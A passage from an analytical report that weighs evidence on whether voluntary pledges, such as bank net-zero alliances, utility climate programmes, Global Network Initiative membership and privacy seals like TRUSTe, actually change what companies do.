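| Lending to euro-area mining companies | −0.9% | −12.5% to +12.2% |
| Worldwide lending to mining | +17% | −4% to +43% |
| Lending to renewable power projects | +9% | −27% to +62% |
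| Borrowers' verified emissions | −1.4% | −7.2% to +4.7% |

The first row is the strongest evidence. If joining made banks cut their lending to the sectors they had promised to deal with, the cut was smaller than 3%. Signers were also 3 percentage points more likely than non-signers to start lending to a new company in those sectors. The worldwide mining figure is also consistent with only a small cut, and it matters because more than three quarters of these banks' mining loans went to companies outside the euro area.

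The evidence on engagement is weaker. Sastry and colleagues matched the register to 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, which must monitor their actual emissions, and checked whether emissions fell after a company's main lender joined. They found no noticeable fall, but the data are also consistent with a 5% cut, which would be respectable for a pledge about two years old. They write in their summary that the estimates rule out "even moderate-sized effects", which describes the lending results better than the emissions results. Even for lending, the estimate for renewable power is imprecise, and the pledge could have raised lending by half or cut it by a quarter.

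The study also found that signers' borrowers were no more likely than other borrowers to set a validated climate target of their own. But fewer than 200 of roughly 1.4 million borrowers had such a target by 2023, so this finding concerns a very unusual group of companies.

In the paper's first version, Sastry and colleagues reported that signers had cut lending to targeted sectors by about 20%, but that the difference disappeared once they took non-signers' lending into account. The later version drops the 20% figure from its summary and reports no reduction in credit. The two versions are therefore consistent about the pledge's effect. A member of the alliance could truthfully have announced a 20% cut, just as the chemical industry could announce a large fall in emissions under Responsible Care, without the pledge having caused it.

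Signers made over 60% of all bank lending in Europe, and the smaller banks that had not signed may have followed their lead. This could explain why Sastry and colleagues found no gap between the two groups. If companies that signers turned away went to non-signers instead, that would have widened the gap, so it cannot explain the finding.

The lending data end in 2023, and the banks' first targets were for 2030. Verner acknowledges in MIT Sloan's *Banks' climate pledges don't add up to change, research finds* that banks still had time and can change their lending quickly. Members did benefit sooner, as their environmental scores from the ratings company MSCI rose by an average of 0.77 on a ten-point scale after the alliance began. That estimate covers only members, so part of the rise may reflect better scores for banks in general.

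### What became of the alliance

The alliance closed before anyone could test its 2030 targets. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), but banks began to leave in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). In August 2025 the steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance, and the alliance closed in October. The equivalent initiative for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left, according to ESG Dive (2025).

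*State of the Banking Transition 2026*, an assessment of 36 large banks by the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, finds that the banks have lowered their climate ambitions overall in the past three years and that some have cancelled targets. None set a new 2030 target in 2026. This overall decline does not show whether former members lowered their ambitions faster than other banks.

The departures offer a second, imperfect test of the pledge. If membership had been holding back a bank's lending to oil companies, that lending should have grown after the bank left. But the political pressure that drove banks out could also have changed their lending directly, and comparing banks that left with those that stayed would not separate the two effects.

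### Do other studies of banks agree?

*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) has a wider geographical reach and finds a similar result. It followed 59 global banking groups from 2015 to 2022, using data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. It covered three older initiatives: the United Nations principles for responsible investment, the United Nations principles for responsible banking, and a task force on disclosing climate risks. Banks in general shifted their lending away from high-emission industries over the period. Signers did not shift by a reliably different amount than non-signers, and the few differences that appeared were temporary or vanished under further checks. The study assigned each borrower the emissions of its industry and country, so it could not detect whether a bank had moved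 from a high-emission steelmaker to a cleaner one.

Bernad, De Haas and Rud (2025), in *Walking the Talk*, reach a more favourable conclusion about banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries, mainly in eastern Europe, Central Asia and North Africa. They interviewed 644 chief executives and heads of credit at 335 banks in 2020 and 2021, and used the answers to build two indices. One is based on questions about management, such as whether a senior person is responsible for environmental matters and whether the bank analyses its climate risks. The other is based on questions about lending, such as whether the bank assesses a loan's environmental impact and how often it rejects applications on environmental or social grounds.

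Of these banks, 29% had signed at least one of three international initiatives, which did not include the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. After adjustment for size, ownership, culture and other traits, signers scored much higher than non-signers, by 0.83 standard deviations on management and 0.47 on lending practices. Companies that borrowed from signers were also 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to have made a green investment in the previous three years. But the definition of a green investment was broad enough to include better lighting, and about 80% of all the companies surveyed had made one.

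This is good evidence that signers differed from non-signers in how they were run, which Sastry and colleagues could not observe, but not that signing caused the difference. The survey covered each bank only once, so it cannot show whether the green practices came before or after the signature. The management index also overlaps with the commitments in some of the initiatives, so a high score may show only that a bank kept its promise.

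The dates make it even less likely that signing caused the borrowers' investments. The companies' survey answers, given in 2018 and 2019, covered the previous three years, but the number of banks signing peaked in 2019, so many of the investments must have come before the bank's pledge. Bernad and colleagues also show that companies with green investments were more likely to choose a signer from among the banks within five kilometres, which suggests that green companies and green banks find each other. They accept that their data cannot separate this sorting from a real influence on borrowers, and argue that either would show that the pledges are more than greenwashing.

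A pledge can be a useful sign of which banks already take climate risk seriously, even if it changes none of them. That may be enough for a customer choosing a bank, but a government deciding whether to rely on pledges instead of rules needs to know whether they change what banks do. The European study provides much stronger evidence on that question. Its null result may not apply to poorer countries, where, as Bernad and colleagues point out, standards start lower and there is more room to improve.

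Narrower promises may do better. Bernad and colleagues cite a study by Green and Vallée, which found that banks' policies to stop financing coal can reduce carbon emissions. A coal policy specifies which business a bank will give up, whereas a net-zero commitment lets each bank decide how to get there. But they also cite work by Kacperczyk and Peydró, which found that climate-committed banks cut credit to high-carbon companies, but the companies' environmental performance did not improve.

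### American utilities: early and late joiners

Signers of the same pledge can have different motives, and the Climate Challenge, an older programme that ran from 1995 to 2000, shows how much this can matter. American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gases. Each utility chose its own commitment, had to report on it every year, and could leave at any time without penalty. The industry wanted to prevent regulation, and the department encouraged this hope, stating that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". The utilities that signed produced about 60% of the carbon emissions from American utilities.

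Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, some of which had joined a voluntary programme to cut emissions. Early joiners, which helped negotiate the programme and signed at an official ceremony in March 1995, reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants. Late joiners, which signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, did not. There was no significant difference between participants as a whole and non-participants.

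Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states than late joiners, had closer ties to the trade association and were more visible. They had also invested more in pollution controls before joining, and the programme offered possible credit for early cuts if the government later imposed limits. By the time the late joiners signed up, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho interpret late joining as mostly symbolic.

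Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the pattern suggests. To account for selection, they first estimated each utility's chance of joining early, late or never from traits such as how its state's members of Congress voted on environmental bills, and then related those estimates to emissions. This works only if such traits affect emissions solely through joining. A state with green politicians may also have its own rules that push utilities to cut emissions, and the programme's estimated effect would then include those cuts.

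Delmas and Montes-Sancho modelled carbon dioxide per unit of electricity in each year rather than the change since joining. Early joiners that were cleaner from the start could therefore look as if the programme had helped them, unless the adjustment for selection fully removed that initial difference. They also held constant the share of electricity that each utility made from fossil fuels. This makes utilities more comparable, but it hides much of the benefit if a utility cut its emissions by replacing coal with nuclear or wind power, which the programme encouraged.

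The programme also had few late joiners. Only 18 of its 124 agreements date from after the ceremony, although one agreement could cover several utilities. A real effect in such a small group could easily go undetected. As with the White House AI commitments, the early joiners may simply have been further along when they signed.

### Companies with net-zero and science-based targets

Outside banking, most large companies in high-emission industries now have a climate target of some kind. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) report that the number of companies with a long-term net-zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, out of a worldwide sample of 1,972. They compared each company's emissions before and after it adopted its target with those of companies that had not adopted one, matched on earlier characteristics. Their main data cover about 1,600 companies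 from 2015 to 2023.

Dietz and Hastreiter found no large or immediate reduction. Most of their estimates suggested lower emissions among adopters, but were too imprecise to distinguish a gradual decline from no effect. Part of the imprecision comes from the commercial database, which uses a modelled figure when a company does not disclose its emissions. That figure is a poor guide to what the company has changed. They therefore repeated the analysis with more carefully constructed figures, but these exist for only about 200 companies.

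Their findings on management are more informative. Companies that adopted a target later improved in the more demanding kinds of climate planning, but the improvement often began shortly before the announcement. Their lead in basic practices seemed to shrink because other companies were catching up. Companies with stronger climate management were also more likely to adopt a target.

If a company starts improving before its pledge, it may have been preparing to make the pledge, in which case the preparation is part of the pledge's effect. Or it may have been changing anyway and announced a target along the way. Dietz and Hastreiter describe the targets as part of a gradual process of organisational change, which fits either explanation.

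A long deadline also makes a lack of early progress hard to interpret. A company with a 2050 target may be ignoring it or waiting for cheaper technology and clearer government policy before it invests. The damage to the climate is the same in both cases, because warming depends on the total carbon released over the whole period.

Science-based targets are meant to be stricter. A company submits its plan to the Science Based Targets initiative, an independent body that checks whether the planned cuts are in line with the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The initiative's validation doesn't cover what the company does afterwards. Dietz and Hastreiter review four recent difference-in-differences studies of these targets. They report that companies that adopted the targets already differed substantially from those that didn't, and that the targets had limited average effects in the short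 term. Two of the four studies have comparison groups that make them more credible than a plain comparison of adopters with non-adopters. Salerno and Sampagnaro compared early adopters with later ones, and Sun and colleagues matched adopters with similar companies.

More favourable findings tend to come from studies that are worse at dealing with selection. Acharya and colleagues found that companies with net-zero pledges emit less than others, but they compared companies at a single point in time. Earlier studies of shorter-term targets found that having a target explained little by itself. Companies were more likely to meet their targets, or to cut emissions under them, when the targets were demanding or were set for total emissions. This does not prove that ambition helps, since a company that already knows how it will cut its emissions can promise more.

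### Technology companies

None of these studies examines technology companies separately. Dietz and Hastreiter chose their sample from high-emission industries, reasoning that many highly valued technology companies have relatively small carbon footprints. That reason for excluding technology companies is weaker now that AI data centres use so much electricity.

The main climate pledges in the sector are RE100, The Climate Pledge and science-based targets. RE100 members promise to use only renewable electricity. Signers of The Climate Pledge, which Amazon co-founded in 2019, commit to net-zero carbon by 2040. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple have each joined at least one of the three. Very few data-centre operators of similar size have never signed a pledge, so there are too few non-signers to determine whether the pledges had any effect.

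Even which group emits less depends on how companies count the emissions from their electricity, and they can do so in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the local grid's average emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh). The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, so a company that buys enough renewable energy certificates can report zero emissions from electricity. In the invented example below, two companies use the same grid, which emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. The signer buys certificates for all of its electricity and the non-signer buys none.

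| Invented figures | Signer | Non-signer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 10 million MWh | 5 million MWh |
| Location-based emissions | 4 million tonnes | 2 million tonnes |
| Market-based emissions | 0 | 2 million tonnes |
| Location-based emissions per MWh | 0.4 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes |

The signer's location-based emissions are twice the non-signer's in total but the same per unit of electricity, and its market-based emissions are zero. If the signer doubled its electricity use to train AI models and bought twice as many certificates, its location-based emissions would rise to 8 million tonnes and its market-based emissions would stay at zero.

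Neither method measures how much the signer's purchases reduced emissions. A long-term contract that gets a new wind farm built reduces emissions but barely changes the signer's location-based figure. The market-based method counts certificates from a decades-old dam in full, even though buying them may not reduce emissions at all. An RE100 member's low market-based figure therefore shows only that the company kept its promise to buy renewable electricity.

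Dividing emissions by revenue, the usual way to compare companies of different sizes, also distorts comparisons. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that higher prices lower emissions per unit of revenue even if nothing physical has changed. A company that can charge more for scarce AI computing would therefore appear to be getting cleaner. Renting data centres lowers the emissions a company reports from its own electricity use, because emissions from running its models in someone else's data centre count instead as supply-chain emissions, which are much less certain. Supply-chain emissions also include those from making chips and building materials, so a company that is expanding fast will report higher emissions before its new data centres serve any customers.

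The AI boom also undermines comparisons over time. If the companies that signed climate pledges also built the most data centres, their emissions would have risen faster than other companies' for reasons unrelated to the pledge, and a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly include that difference in the pledge's effect. Comparing emissions per megawatt-hour avoids some of this bias but leaves out the growth in total emissions, which is what affects the climate.

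## Do members of the Global Network Initiative respect users' rights more than other companies?

The Global Network Initiative is one of the few technology pledges that allow a direct comparison of signers with non-signers. Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Since 2015 a separate research group, Ranking Digital Rights, has scored members and non-members on the same questions.

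The Initiative began in 2008 with 22 members, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Facebook had joined by 2014. Human rights groups, investors and academics also belong. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) lists 125 members in total. Only fifteen companies were due for assessment in the round that began in 2024.

### What members promise and who checks

A member must obey the law wherever it operates. Where that law falls short of international human rights standards, the company must look for ways to avoid or reduce the harm. Human Rights Watch gives an example from the first assessments, in which a government asked a company to block search results for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, the government did not reply, and the results stayed up.

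The promise, however, is about how a company decides. Roggensack (2019), writing as a member of the Initiative's board in *Shaping Global Norms by Promoting Rights-respecting Practices in the ICT Sector*, says the Initiative's principles don't mandate a specific outcome. A company that gives a dissident's emails to the police may have kept its promise if the law required the disclosure and the company first tried to refuse or narrow the demand.

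According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, an outside assessor examines each member company's policies and systems every two or three years, then studies a selection of cases. The board accredits the assessors, who may not take a job with the company for a year after the assessment. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the Initiative's reviewers see the report. The board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the Initiative's principles and is improving. If not, the board can demand corrective action, place the company under special review or end its membership.

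This is much stricter than Responsible Care's early system, in which chemical companies graded themselves. But companies sit on the Global Network Initiative's board alongside the other groups. Members also pay fees that rise with their revenue, so expelling a large company would cost the initiative money.

The sample of cases is also small. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) reports 88 cases at eleven companies, or eight each. A large company can receive thousands of government requests a year, and the Initiative accepts that it cannot tell whether a company handles each one properly.

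The Global Network Initiative's board found all three founding companies compliant in the first round of assessments. In the second round, it found Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. Because every assessed company passed, the results don't show which members do better, and the Initiative doesn't assess non-members for comparison.

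The newest findings and recommendations mostly concern how companies organise themselves. The six companies that completed assessments in 2025 were Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, Wikimedia and Zoom. In *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, Anjum (2026) reports that Verizon requires a specialised human rights review of high-risk demands from foreign governments, and that Google has made its human rights council part of its main compliance body. Zoom was advised to create a human rights team under a senior director, and the African telecoms company MTN was advised to simplify its human rights handbook for local staff who are not specialists.

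### What stays confidential

The public reports combine cases and remove most of the names, so a reader usually cannot tell which company refused which government. In *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, the campaign group Access Now objected that the companies had proposed the cases themselves, from a set that only they knew. It also wanted the Initiative to publish the recommendations made to each company, so that outsiders could check whether the company followed them.

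The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies withheld some information from the assessors by invoking attorney-client privilege. American law also kept the assessors from seeing certain national security requests. The first round of assessments therefore could not examine how the companies had responded to the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, which were the most serious test of the pledge at the time. Human Rights Watch, which sat on the Initiative's board, still called the assessments a milestone, but suggested that future ones look at whether companies challenge secrecy orders in court and protect users by technical means.

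The Initiative replies that companies would share less if their cases became public. It also says in its *Assessment Reports* that anonymity helps members keep pushing back on overbroad demands. This is a good reason to hide which company refused which government, since a government could retaliate against a named company, but it is a weaker reason to withhold totals. The Initiative could publish how many of a company's cases ended in refusal, a narrower demand or full compliance without naming any government.

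The Global Network Initiative has addressed some of the criticism. By 2019, according to Roggensack, its academics, investors and campaigners were also suggesting cases. It opened the current round of reviews to members outside the board (Aung 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*). The 2025 recommendations to Zoom, MTN and Wikimedia are public and name the company, which is close to what Access Now had asked for.

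### The outside ranking

Ranking Digital Rights reads what companies publish and scores more than 300 aspects of their policies, grouped under governance, freedom of expression and privacy. No large internet company scored above 50% in the latest edition.

Members led the early rankings in the Ranking Digital Rights Corporate Accountability Index. In 2017 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook took the top four places among internet companies, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Companies Again Top Ranking Digital Rights 2017 Corporate Accountability Index* (2017). They did so again in 2018, when Yahoo was part of Oath. That year the index covered 22 internet and telecoms companies, and members held the top seven scores for governance. If the order were random, the chance of seven given companies filling the top seven places would be 1 in 170,544.

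The overlap between the pledge and the index might explain that result, which is clearly not due to chance. The governance questions covered senior oversight, human rights impact assessments and consultation with outsiders, among other things. The Global Network Initiative's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* (2018) points out that members commit to these same things, and that the index's standards build partly on the Initiative's principles. Rebecca MacKinnon, who founded the index, had also helped to found the Initiative. None of this means that the scores were biased towards members, but a high governance score partly measures whether a member kept its promise to set up certain procedures. A non-member that protected users in some other way would get less credit.

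### The 2025 and 2026 scores

*Ranking digital rights*, a summary by the sustainable-finance research library Altiorem, lists the 2025 scores of fourteen internet companies. Microsoft came first with 50%, followed by Alphabet (Google's parent) with 49% and Meta with 47%. Apple and the South Korean company Kakao had 44%, ByteDance 43%, X 40% and Yandex 37%. Alibaba and Baidu had 33%, Tencent 30%, Samsung 28%, and Amazon and the Russian company VK 27%.

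The top three are the only ranked companies on the Initiative's list of those due for assessment in 2024/25. The list leaves out observers and the newest members, so it is a good but imperfect guide to membership. Yahoo, another member, was not ranked because its private-equity ownership no longer fitted the selection rules. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) describes Yahoo's earlier results as comparatively favourable.

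A second comparison uses the 2026 ranking of twelve telecoms companies, which covers policies in force on 31 August 2025, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026). The same membership list therefore applies. Three of the companies are on it: MTN (42%), Telenor (38%) and Orange (36%). The other nine scored between 14% (the Qatari company Ooredoo) and 57% (Telefónica), according to the 2026 edition of Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*.

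| Companies compared | Members' average | Non-members' average | Gap in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 internet companies | 48.7% | 35.1% | 14 |
| The 6 American internet companies | 48.7% | 37.0% | 12 |
| The same without Amazon | 48.7% | 42.0% | 7 |
| All 12 telecoms companies | 38.7% | 32.2% | 6 |
| The 5 European telecoms companies | 37.0% | 45.3% | −8 |

The first row exaggerates the difference that membership makes. All three internet members are American, while eight of the eleven non-members are Chinese, Russian or South Korean. Chinese companies, for example, disclose nothing about their own government's demands for censorship or user data. Comparing only American companies removes that problem but leaves three members and three non-members, and Amazon accounts for nearly half of the remaining gap.

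A permutation test supports the same caution. If companies were ordered at random, three named companies would fill the top three places once in 364 times among fourteen, but once in 20 among six. One in 20 is exactly the customary 5% threshold, and it is the strongest result possible with three companies on each side. The telecoms result is well within chance, because three companies picked at random from the twelve would do at least as well as the members about 28% of the time.

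In Europe, non-members score higher, mainly because of Telefónica. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists both Telefónica and Vodafone among the members assessed in 2018/19. Telefónica was not on the list for the next round, and neither company was on the list for 2024/25. Their scores may partly reflect habits they formed as members.

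The overall score also covers subjects outside the pledge, such as targeted advertising. On government demands, the pledge's subject, Alphabet leads with 82%, but Apple, which has not joined, comes second with 72%, ahead of Meta (68%) and Microsoft. The average for all fourteen companies is 41%. Alphabet's lead over the average is much larger here than on advertising or data handling, as one would expect if the pledge had worked, but Apple shows the same pattern. Ranking Digital Rights reports that American companies have for a decade disclosed more than others about government requests, which suggests that much of the difference has to do with where companies are based.

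### Did membership cause the difference?

The index has no scores for the internet companies from before they joined, so we can't compare them before and after joining. Google and Microsoft joined in 2008 and Facebook by 2014, but the index first appeared in 2015.

The telecoms companies allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Vodafone, Telefónica and Orange were already among the top four in their sector in the March 2017 ranking, before they joined the Initiative. This is a clear selection effect, although they then belonged to a separate group, the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, whose commitment to similar principles may have helped them. By the 2018 ranking, the Initiative's telecoms members had improved more than the rest of the sector. This is the best evidence in these rankings that joining made a difference, but part of the gain may again be credit for setting up the promised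 procedures.

MTN, a newer member that had its first assessment in 2025, rose from sixth place among telecoms companies in 2022 to second in 2026. Over the same period, the Mexican company América Móvil, which does not appear on the Initiative's list, also rose four places, from seventh to third (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026). MTN's rise is therefore weak evidence that the pledge works.

Twitter is the clearest case of a company that scored high without being a member. Hendrix (2022), in *Ranking Digital Rights*, reports that it led the 2022 ranking with 56%, mainly because of its policies on freedom of expression. It does not appear on any of the Initiative's assessment lists since 2014. Elon Musk then bought the company, renamed it X and eliminated its human rights team. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and by 2025 its score had fallen to 40%. Ranking Digital Rights'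 *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (2025) calls this the largest drop in the index's history. Microsoft, a member throughout, stayed at 50%.

Twitter's rise and fall show that the people in charge can affect a company's respect for users' rights more than a pledge does. Membership might have made the reversal more embarrassing, but it could not have prevented it, because a new owner can withdraw the company from a voluntary body.

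Some non-members have also been catching up. Between 2017 and 2025, Yandex rose from 28% to 37% and Tencent from 22% to 30%, while Alphabet fell from 65% to 49% and Microsoft from 62% to 50%. The index added questions on algorithms and targeted advertising in 2020, which lowered most companies' scores, so the members' declines do not show that their conduct became worse. Ranking Digital Rights attributes the Chinese companies' recent gains to a regulatory crackdown at home and pressure from international investors, so the non-members' progress does not look like a spillover from the pledge.

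### Do members refuse governments more often?

A company can score well for explaining how it handles government demands and still hand over whatever a government asks for. Seven of the fourteen internet companies don't publish how many demands for user data they receive and comply with.

The known examples of company conduct do not show a clear divide between members and non-members. Roggensack credits members with being the first in the industry to report on law-enforcement requests and with campaigning successfully for the right to disclose more. But of the eight large technology companies that campaigned for surveillance reform after Snowden's revelations, four were members. In 2025 the British government pressed Apple, a non-member, to build a way into its users' encrypted data. Apple instead withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users, which avoided building the backdoor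 but left those users less protected than before.

X is an example in the other direction, since it complied with a larger share of government demands under Musk than Twitter had before. This change within a single company is more informative than a comparison between companies, but it doesn't show what effect membership would have had.

Comparing such compliance rates across companies can mislead even when the figures exist, because a company that rejects baseless demands may stop receiving them. Suppose a government sends two companies 1,000 demands each, and 300 of them in each case have no proper legal basis. A strict company rejects those 300 and complies with 70%, while a lax one complies with all 1,000. If officials then stop sending baseless demands to the strict company, it will receive 700 the next year and comply with every one. Both companies will report a rate of 100%, although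 the strict one is still protecting 300 more users. A fair comparison would require sending members and non-members similar demands, or having independent reviewers judge a random sample from both. The Initiative's assessors have the access to conduct such a review for members, but nobody has it for non-members.

Users' rights also extend beyond government demands, and members promise little about how they use data commercially. IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found 43.9 million privacy violations linked to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The case concerned the misuse of Facebook users' data, so it does not show that Meta broke its promise to the Initiative. Verizon and AT&T allow a closer comparison, because both are American telecoms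 companies but only Verizon is on the Initiative's list. IBTimes UK's *Your Location Data Exposed* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the communications regulator's power to pursue fines of roughly $100 million against the two of them over allegations that both had mishandled their customers' location data.

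## Do privacy pledges and seals predict better practice or fewer enforcement actions?

In the United States, regulators can act against a company that breaks a public privacy promise, even if no law required the promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regards a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. If a company promises to encrypt customers' data and doesn't, the FTC does not have to show that any law required encryption. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

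The first penalty is often light because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it usually settles for an order that the company must obey for years, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

Signing a pledge therefore creates a liability that a competitor who promised nothing doesn't have, and this can make signers look worse in a count of enforcement actions. Suppose ten signers and ten non-signers have equally poor security. All ten signers promised reasonable security when they signed, but only four of the non-signers promise it anywhere. A regulator that could act only against deception could bring ten cases against signers and four against non-signers. The real gap is probably smaller, because most companies make promises in a privacy policy and regulators can also use laws that apply to every company.

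Studies that measure conduct directly avoid this problem. Two of them used software to test websites and apps rather than relying on what companies published about themselves.

### Websites with a privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to show that they met its privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe's founding companies wanted private certification as an alternative to FTC regulation. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals in place of comprehensive rules.

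To check whether sites with a seal were safer, Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman matched these ratings to the membership lists of TRUSTe and a smaller competitor, BBBOnLine, for about half a million of the most visited sites.

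| Group of sites | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

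For TRUSTe, the first probability was 0.17% and the second 0.38%. This is adverse selection, and a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

Part of the gap reflects the kind of site that bought a seal. TRUSTe's members tended to run sites with forms and downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a static page can. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were still significantly more likely to fail. But his estimates imply that they were about one and a half times as likely, down from more than twice as likely in the full comparison.

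The tests also did not measure what sites had promised TRUSTe. To display its privacy seal, a site mainly had to disclose how it collected and used information. The seal's rules did not forbid bundling spyware with downloads or sending large amounts of email, so a site could follow them and still fail the tests. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, and that some of the worst sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. Edelman argues that visitors read a seal as a general sign of good business practice, whatever its terms. His test is therefore a fair check of whether sites met visitors' expectations, though a poor measure of whether they complied with TRUSTe's rules.

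TRUSTe did little to keep bad sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and certified companies paid it up to $7,999 a year. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained, but New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

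In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe itself of deception, alleging that it had skipped its promised yearly check of members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Edelman concludes that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is weak. If its members had failed at the same rate as other sites, about seven would have failed instead of three, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's members did somewhat worse than others, though that difference was not significant either. The detailed checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman studied it. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

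TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy as the membership grew. Edelman took old membership lists and judged each site by its behaviour at the time of his study. By this measure, 1.8% of the members in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% in January 2006. The second figure is lower than the 5.4% in the table because it covers all members, including less visited sites. Edelman suggests that the well-known early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less trustworthy sites could then benefit from it by buying the seal. He did not observe sites before they joined, so his results cannot show whether the seal changed any site's behaviour.

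### Certified children's apps

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A company can have its app or website certified by a "safe harbour" programme, a private body that the FTC has approved to check compliance. Certified companies face more lenient enforcement, so a count of COPPA enforcement actions would make signers look better than they are.

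*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. The researchers ran each app on a phone for ten minutes while software tapped the screen at random, and recorded what data left the phone. Random taps cannot count as a parent's consent, so any app that sent location or contact details did so without parental consent.

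Reyes and colleagues then looked for certified apps by searching for seals and for mentions in privacy policies, because only two of the seven safe-harbour programmes listed the apps or developers they had certified. The researchers found 237 apps.

| Share of apps that sent | Certified apps (237) | All children's apps (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
| Any location or contact data without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
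| GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Email addresses | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Details of nearby Wi-Fi hotspots | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Identifiers to services that ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Personal data or identifiers without standard encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |

Certified apps were about twice as likely as the full set of apps to send location or contact data without consent. Wi-Fi hotspot details, which can reveal a phone's location, account for nearly all of the difference. The two groups sent GPS coordinates and email addresses at almost the same rates, and certified apps were somewhat better at encrypting data. Reyes and colleagues conclude that certified apps were not appreciably better and may have been worse, but the evidence that they were worse is weaker.

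Results differed widely between programmes. Ten of the 24 apps certified by TRUSTe sent location or contact data, compared with two of the 109 certified by CARU and ESRB, the advertising and games industry bodies. The TRUSTe apps came from seven companies, and apps by the same developer often share code, so a few developers could account for TRUSTe's poor result. The better result for CARU and ESRB may be due to chance, since about five of their apps would have sent such data at the average rate for all the apps. Still, an average across all seven programmes could hide some that work.

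The developers of all 5,855 apps had to agree to comply with COPPA to be listed in their section of Google's app store. The study therefore compared apps whose developers had only made this promise to Google with apps that also had a certificate, so it provides little evidence about companies that promised nothing. Reyes and colleagues also did not match apps by popularity, type or advertising. Developers that depend heavily on advertising may be more likely to seek certification because they face more legal risk, in which case certified apps could look bad even if certification improved them.

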